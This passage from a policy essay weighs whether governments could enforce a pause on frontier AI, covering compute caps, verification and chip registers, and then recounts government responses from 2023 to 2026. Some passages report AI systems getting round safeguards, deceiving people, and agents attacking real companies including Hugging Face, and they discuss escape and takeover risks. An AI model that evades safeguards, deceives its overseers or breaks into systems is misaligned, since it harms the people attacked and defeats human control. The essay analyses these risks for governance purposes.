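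Short timelines also make an early start more valuable. Starting a year sooner has the same effect as shortening the lead time by a year. For the five-year system, it raises the chance of being ready in time from 31% to 40% with the three-year median, but only from 71% to 76% with the ten-year median.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance is crude. With a three-year median, it implies a 21% chance of arrival in the next 12 months. If the true chance starts lower and rises, with the same median, measures that take one or two years are more likely to be ready in time than the table suggests, and those that take five or ten are less likely. Being ready also doesn't guarantee success, since a government might have inspectors in place and still decide not to order a halt.

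Governments could delay the arrival date by slowing AI progress while they build the enforcement system. Suppose an early, partial slowdown halves the speed of progress and so halves the yearly chance of arrival. The median moves from three years to six, and the chance that a system taking five years to build is ready first rises from 31% to 56%. If the slowdown begins a year late, the chance is 50%.

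Halving the speed of AI progress would take strong restrictions, but perhaps not complete ones. If compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, as in the earlier figures, a cap on training compute alone would slow progress to about 44% of its normal speed. Governments could start with the few hundred or few thousand biggest clusters, which they can find soonest. A milder slowdown would achieve much less. If Amodei's waiting periods delayed dangerous AI by four months, which is within the range Lifland estimated for one milestone, the chance that the five-year system would be ready in time would rise only from 31% to 34%.

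### How a cap wears out

A compute cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and they may improve much faster than the threefold a year used in the draft treaty. Peter Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold a year.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s a few months today. As algorithms improve, the same run needs fewer chips, until it fits on fewer than 16 and the owner no longer has to register them:

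| Yearly fall in the operations needed | The treaty's 100-fold gap between monitored and forbidden runs closes after | The run fits on fewer than 16 chips after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 3.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

Large clusters are the easiest to find, so enforcement gets harder as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous run needs. If the full system took five years to build and algorithms improved threefold a year, the run would need about 400 chips by the time inspectors were ready, which a register could still cover. At tenfold a year it would need only one chip, and the inspectors would have prepared to look for large clusters.

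Lowering the cap would help only for a while, and Peter Barnett thinks any halt of more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including automated code reviews and sting operations. Many of them depend on people noticing what other people are doing. If AI could do the research itself, even interviews with every leading scientist might not reveal it.

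Enforcement would become even harder once someone had trained a dangerous model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a way to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

Growing chip stocks can also weaken an agreement over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start of a joint pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer learn from new work by the leader. The leader therefore has time to notice and respond. But both countries keep adding chips, so after two years a cheating follower could catch up in under six months. With less time to respond, each country has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other.

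In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being sustainable after 18.9 months, because monitoring then costs the countries more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worth making at all. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an assumed doubling of compute every six months, so they are not forecasts. But they show that cheaper verification could make a pause last longer as well as start sooner.

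The draft treaty may also have a weakness, since it tracks new chips but allows their number to keep growing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in place might let a country break out of the agreement quickly. If everyone dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the riskier option of leaving the chips in place so that people could keep using existing models.

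### Whether to try

The argument that governments should not try a pause because it is unenforceable holds for the most ambitious version. Nobody could set up a worldwide system within a year that protected every secret and found every hidden chip. Starting a pause before the checks worked could also give cheaters an advantage, since only honest countries would slow down. Baker and colleagues warn that verification itself could leak sensitive information and concentrate power if governments used it without restraint.

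In this argument, enforcement is all or nothing, but past governments have accepted partial bans. Less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could already detect. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Testing continued underground, which shows the drawback of a partial ban. A cap on large training runs would similarly push developers towards post-training and smaller models.

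A partial ban on AI would therefore be worth having mainly if it slowed progress while governments built a system for full enforcement. The figures above suggest that it could. A partial ban would be a poor substitute for full enforcement if governments stopped there.

Governments that may want new chip features need to fund the slow research on them while they start with quicker measures such as compiling the register. A feature that takes four years to spread will arrive in 2030 if designers begin now and in 2032 if they wait until 2028. The think tank IFP recommends using the American dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would let the two sides begin before they agree on any limits.

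Most of these preparations are much less burdensome than a pause. Peter Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their production in a few places, developing monitoring devices and requiring companies to report what their models can do. Someone who thinks a pause is premature could support all these measures, because they don't commit anyone to a halt. Even a 31% chance of being ready in time would be a good reason to make the preparations if the alternative was having no means to stop.

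However, preparation alone would not stop AI from becoming harder to restrain. Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain it, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new methods that need far less training compute, and the development, release or escape of a dangerous model. A register of chips would not prevent any of these by itself. Companies can keep improving their algorithms and training stronger models in data centres that the government has listed, inspected and fitted with cameras. To keep the option of a later pause, governments would have to slow some of that work while they built the means to stop it.

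## How governments have answered, 2023 to 2026

Slowing that work would take a government order, and no government has yet ordered a frontier company to stop training a model. From 2023 to 2026, governments mostly answered campaigners' requests for a pause with something milder, such as reporting or audits. A government can also refuse, accept part of the request, or defer the decision to a later date or a larger group of countries.

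### The first replies

Twelve members of the European Parliament sent one of the friendliest replies to the six-month letter, an open letter dated 17 April 2023. They disagreed with the six-month letter's more alarmist claims but agreed that AI was advancing fast enough to need urgent political attention. They asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a world summit on very powerful AI. They also promised to put rules for general-purpose models in the AI law they were already negotiating, and the final law included them.

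Italy came closest to stopping anything, though for reasons unrelated to the danger of stronger models. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. The authority objected to a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the lack of age checks. The service returned on 28 April after OpenAI changed its privacy notices and controls. The order shows that a regulator with existing powers can take a leading AI product off the market within days, whereas a new law takes years.

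At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, less than two months after the letter, Sam Altman asked for an agency to license the most capable models. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, wanted safeguards but said he would be very worried about a flat stop because other countries would not pause. In July, Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Congress still passed no law on frontier AI that year.

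Britain published its AI white paper on 29 March 2023, as news of the letter spread. The paper proposed no new regulator and left existing ones to apply general principles. In October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, cited the warning about extinction in a speech, but he told people not to lose sleep over it yet and said Britain would not rush to regulate. At his Bletchley Park summit in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said that understanding the risks was especially urgent because AI was changing so quickly. The summit also led to the expert review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

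Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further by requiring companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The letter had set its limit at GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. So a company could use about five times that much compute before it had to tell the government. Companies also had to report clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full theoretical speed could finish a 10²⁶-operation run in under 12 days.

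The order also gave the speed of AI progress as a reason to hurry, stating in its opening section that this progress compelled the United States to lead. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists measures to strengthen American innovation and competition alongside the order's safeguards.

### A promise to stop, and a law that can withdraw a model

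Governments obtained something closer to a pause in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to set limits on acceptable risk. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those limits. This was a partial acceptance of the case for pausing, but each company chose its own limits and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and no government could enforce the promise.

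The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose a systemic risk. The developer has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine developers and, if necessary, make them restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

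That power can stop a model from being sold, but a company in California could keep training the same model and using it at home. Governments were also far from the campaigners on compute thresholds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training at a tenth of the compute that triggers required tests under European law, and a hundredth of the compute that triggered a required report under Biden's order.

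### Acceleration in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. American companies had been required to report for less than a year. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. On 23 January he ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

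The next world summit, in Paris in February 2025, was supposed to continue the work begun at Bletchley. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, used it to advertise €109 billion of investment in AI in France. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, which was mild and did not mention a pause. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity and warned governments that by 2026 or 2027 AI might be like a new country of geniuses. Although this was a clear claim that time was short, governments responded by investing more.

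In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which described "a race to achieve global dominance". As the Arms Control Association explains, the White House then believed that leaving companies alone was the best way to beat China. The plan did give some attention to safety by including government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

In 2025 Congress also considered a moratorium on regulating AI, rather than on developing it. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. The vote is evidence of a limited kind of political will, because nearly every senator, whatever they thought of AI, chose to preserve the states' power to regulate it.

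### Washington returns to testing

Trump's policy became more cautious in 2026. On 1 June he signed an order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which lets the government examine powerful models before their public release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* compares it with the policy he had scrapped 17 months earlier. The order allows the government 30 days for each review. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump was due to sign it in late May, but he delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor who had advised him on AI.

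Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 made it much less burdensome, but even a 90-day review would not have paused AI development. The review comes before public release, so a company can presumably keep training, and keep using the new model in its own research, while officials examine it.

The White House wanted Congress to be just as restrained. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises the proposal as creating no new regulatory bodies and overriding state AI laws. Some members of Congress wanted more. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act in the same week that Trump signed the order. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the day after the signing.

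### Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, is the most prominent American politician to ask for a pause. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on building AI data centres, partly because of their effects on communities and electricity bills. In August 2026 he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoting their companies' safety pledges back to them (Stanciuc, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, 2026). He told them, "It is not too late to avoid disaster" (Ya Libnan, *Sen. Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026), and threatened that the Senate would act if they did not.

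His September appeal, *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026), relied more openly on short timelines. He quoted Ajeya Cotra, an independent investigator of the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra thought the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, expected extremely rapid advances over the next six months, and was not sure there would be another warning "before it's too late". Sanders combined this with the executives' admissions that they could not fully control their models, and concluded that it would be irresponsible to let them build stronger ones.

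On 23 September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, chair of the House Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It combines two proposals that campaigners had made separately, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules and can review models. The bill's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also commit the government to seeking a ban abroad through agreements and export controls.

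The bill's definition of superintelligence is its weakest part. Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. That is much closer to AGI than to the Future of Life Institute's definition of superintelligence, and some models on sale in late 2026 might already qualify. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive people, which leading models already do. The new department would supervise the destruction of illegal systems, so a literal reading of the bill might oblige it to destroy products that people use every day.

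The pause on other advanced AI is easier to defend because it has a purpose and a way to end, but it could still last a long time. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed most of its agencies about nine months after President Bush proposed it in June 2002, and those agencies already existed. A department of AI would have to recruit experts and then write rules while the science is incomplete, so a pause of more than a year seems likely.

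Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the bill's sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people would not accept a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders had already urged Trump, in a post on 20 September (Sanders, 2026), to negotiate a pause and a ban with Xi Jinping, and compared such a treaty to the nuclear agreements between Reagan and Gorbachev.

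Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, whose members had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections may give a new version a better chance, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

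### Trump and Beijing reject the slowdown

Trump had dismissed the idea before the bill appeared. When reporters asked him about Amodei's September essay, he called the people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force, according to Stanciuc. On 14 September he wrote a series of posts calling the risks a hoax. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. According to Hsiao, he alleged a conspiracy that benefits China.

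Trump's question about motives is fair, and left-wing critics of the executives ask it too. His argument about China is less consistent. He told the United Nations on 22 September that America was ahead "by a lot" and that whoever won superintelligence would win. If America were that far ahead, it could give up some of its lead for safety more easily than it could in a close race. Trump also seems to accept the executives' claim that AI will be powerful enough to decide which country wins, but not their claim that it might escape its owners.

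Reports of Beijing's reply differ on which ministry said what. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who told a press conference on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), citing the state-run *Global Times*, attributes a harsher remark to the Commerce Ministry, that the essay was further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". But according to The News International, the Commerce Ministry was responding to a different charge, that Chinese companies had copied American models by distillation. The Foreign Ministry's statement is the safer guide to China's official position, because a named spokesman made it in public.

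Guo did not reject a joint slowdown as such. He was responding to an essay that also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Xiang Ligang, one of three researchers the *Global Times* interviewed, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute made a similar point about how Beijing saw the request. China therefore refused Amodei's terms, and it might respond differently to an offer without export controls.

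China has preferred to talk about international institutions. In July 2025, three days after the United States published its AI Action Plan, China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The organisation would give China a voice in setting the rules without committing it to slow its AI development.

### Europe and the United Nations

European governments also ruled out a halt in September 2026, according to Hsiao, and Britain declined to support Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence. But many of them wanted stronger controls. Finland and Norway led the main statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Finland published it on 21 September, leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries had signed it, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, as had the president of the European Commission.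 The statement stayed open for more signatures, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on Finland's list.

The signatories said that everyone "must act now". Their reasons were that AI systems had recently got round safeguards and broken into real computers, and that scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace control. They asked for three things:

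1. Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore a new international institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

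The tests and reports are substitutes for a pause. The institution defers the decision on a pause, but it is useful because a body that meets when AI crosses a threshold could in principle order a halt at that point. The statement does not name a threshold or set a deadline for creating the institution. Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, responded by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

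At the General Assembly the next day, the secretary-general, António Guterres, used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing" of AI, the word Amodei had chosen ten days earlier. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, adds that Macron and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The executives had told the public eleven days earlier that AI had to slow down, but their requests to the Council, the body with the most formal power over states, were closer to what governments were already offering.

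### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

AI was on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Washington that week. According to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries agreed to create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House's name for the dialogue, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading, because Trump had just adopted "super intelligence" as his word for all AI. He thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text refers to AI throughout. So the governments have not agreed to discuss a ban on superintelligence in the campaigners' sense, though they could still raise it.

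Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel's usefulness depends on those details. If an escaped AI from one country attacked the other's power grid, a call could prevent the victim from mistaking the attack for an act of war. But the calling government would have to admit that it had lost control of a system, so it might delay the call as long as possible. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

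The nuclear test talks between the United States and the Soviet Union are a hopeful precedent. The talks began in 1958, and the two countries signed a partial test ban in 1963, less than two months after agreeing on their hotline that June. The hotline was more a sign of better relations than the cause of the treaty. American and Chinese officials have talked much less about AI. They held their first official dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does limit AI, although neither side was likely to want AI to make that decision.

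### The White House accord

Trump's answer to the executives came on 29 September, when six of them joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names them as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of control:

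1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

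The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. These are sensible measures, and the accord covers models that break into other systems, which shows that the summer's incidents had an effect. But the accord does not require any company to slow down, and each company's auditors report to its own board rather than to a government. OpenAI's September halt was still in force when Brockman signed, but the accord does not require the company to halt again.

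The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". A supporter and an opponent of regulation could both sign or applaud it because it did not settle their disagreement.

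Biden had obtained a similar agreement three years earlier. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised him that they would test their models internally and externally before release, and Nvidia joined them in September. Every company that signed Trump's accord except xAI had already made a voluntary promise to the White House about testing. The new accord adds the board committee and a regular check on whether the controls work. AI advanced a great deal between the two agreements, but the federal government still relied mainly on voluntary promises to restrain the companies.

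### The leaked bill and the states

Anthropic was meanwhile asking Congress for less than Amodei's essays might suggest. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

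The most important clause would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, officials may be unable to prove that a catastrophe is imminent until it is too late to prevent it. Amodei's outline of 30 November is much stricter on companies and leaves states freer. He may have changed his position because of the backlash or because he had become more worried. He also welcomed the hotline in that essay and described the accord as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That description is generous, because an outside auditor may have far less access than an employee.

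State governments have been more willing to use the law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials on 18 September to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI four days later. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's argument that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A large award of damages would give AI companies a financial reason to be careful, and a court could make one without deciding whether superintelligence is near. But courts award damages after the harm has happened, so this would not help if the harm killed everyone.

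### Whether warnings led to restraint or acceleration

The official answers can be sorted by what governments gave in place of a pause and why:

| Answer | Kind | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament members' letter, April 2023 | Substitution | AI's rapid progress |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Substitution | Safety and security, and the need to lead as AI speeds up |
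| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Substitution | Possible catastrophe, and rapid, uncertain progress |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Partial acceptance | Severe risks from frontier models |
| EU AI Act, August 2024 | Substitution, with power to withdraw a model | Health, safety and rights |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Refusal | Winning the race |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Substitution | Innovation and security |
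| Trump's reply to the executives, September 2026 | Refusal | The lead over China; the danger is a hoax |
| Beijing's reply to Amodei, September 2026 | Refusal of his terms | The essay was confrontational |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Substitution and deferral | Recent incidents, and warnings about the pace |
| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Deferral | Risks, benefits and incidents |
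| White House accord, September 2026 | Substitution | Companies can police themselves |

Italy's order is missing because it was not an answer to anyone who wanted a pause.

When governments mentioned timing, they usually talked about how fast AI was advancing instead of predicting when AGI or superintelligence would arrive, understandably, since a leader who endorsed a forecast would look foolish if it was wrong. But concern about speed alone seldom led them to restrain anyone. The stronger measures tended to follow things AI had already done, while the forecasts of 2023 and early 2025 led to less. Trump's June order came after Claude Mythos Preview had shown what a frontier model could do to computer security, and the September statements and agreements came after OpenAI's agents had attacked real companies.

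This pattern is a problem for the case for waiting. A government that acts only after an incident can deal with dangers that give small warnings first, but it will act too late on a danger that gives none. Cotra feared that the attack on Hugging Face might be the last small warning.

It is harder to blame the warnings for acceleration. The forecasts that alarm campaigners also make AI look more valuable, and both American administrations cited its rapid progress as a reason for America to lead. But Trump revoked Biden's order as part of a wider reversal of Biden's policies, and companies were planning huge data centres because they expected huge profits. Governments would probably have tried to speed up AI even if they had heard no warnings of extinction. The warnings clearly failed to stop them. Most likely, the warnings led to more testing and more public discussion, while the race went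 on at least as fast.

Political will has also been weakest in the two countries whose governments could halt most frontier development. Both have refused so far, and the countries that signed the Call for Control have few frontier companies to restrain. Some signatories do have leverage. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, signed, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced AI chips. The Netherlands and its allies could slow the growth of computing power in both America and China by restricting sales of those machines, but they asked for common standards and shared reports instead.
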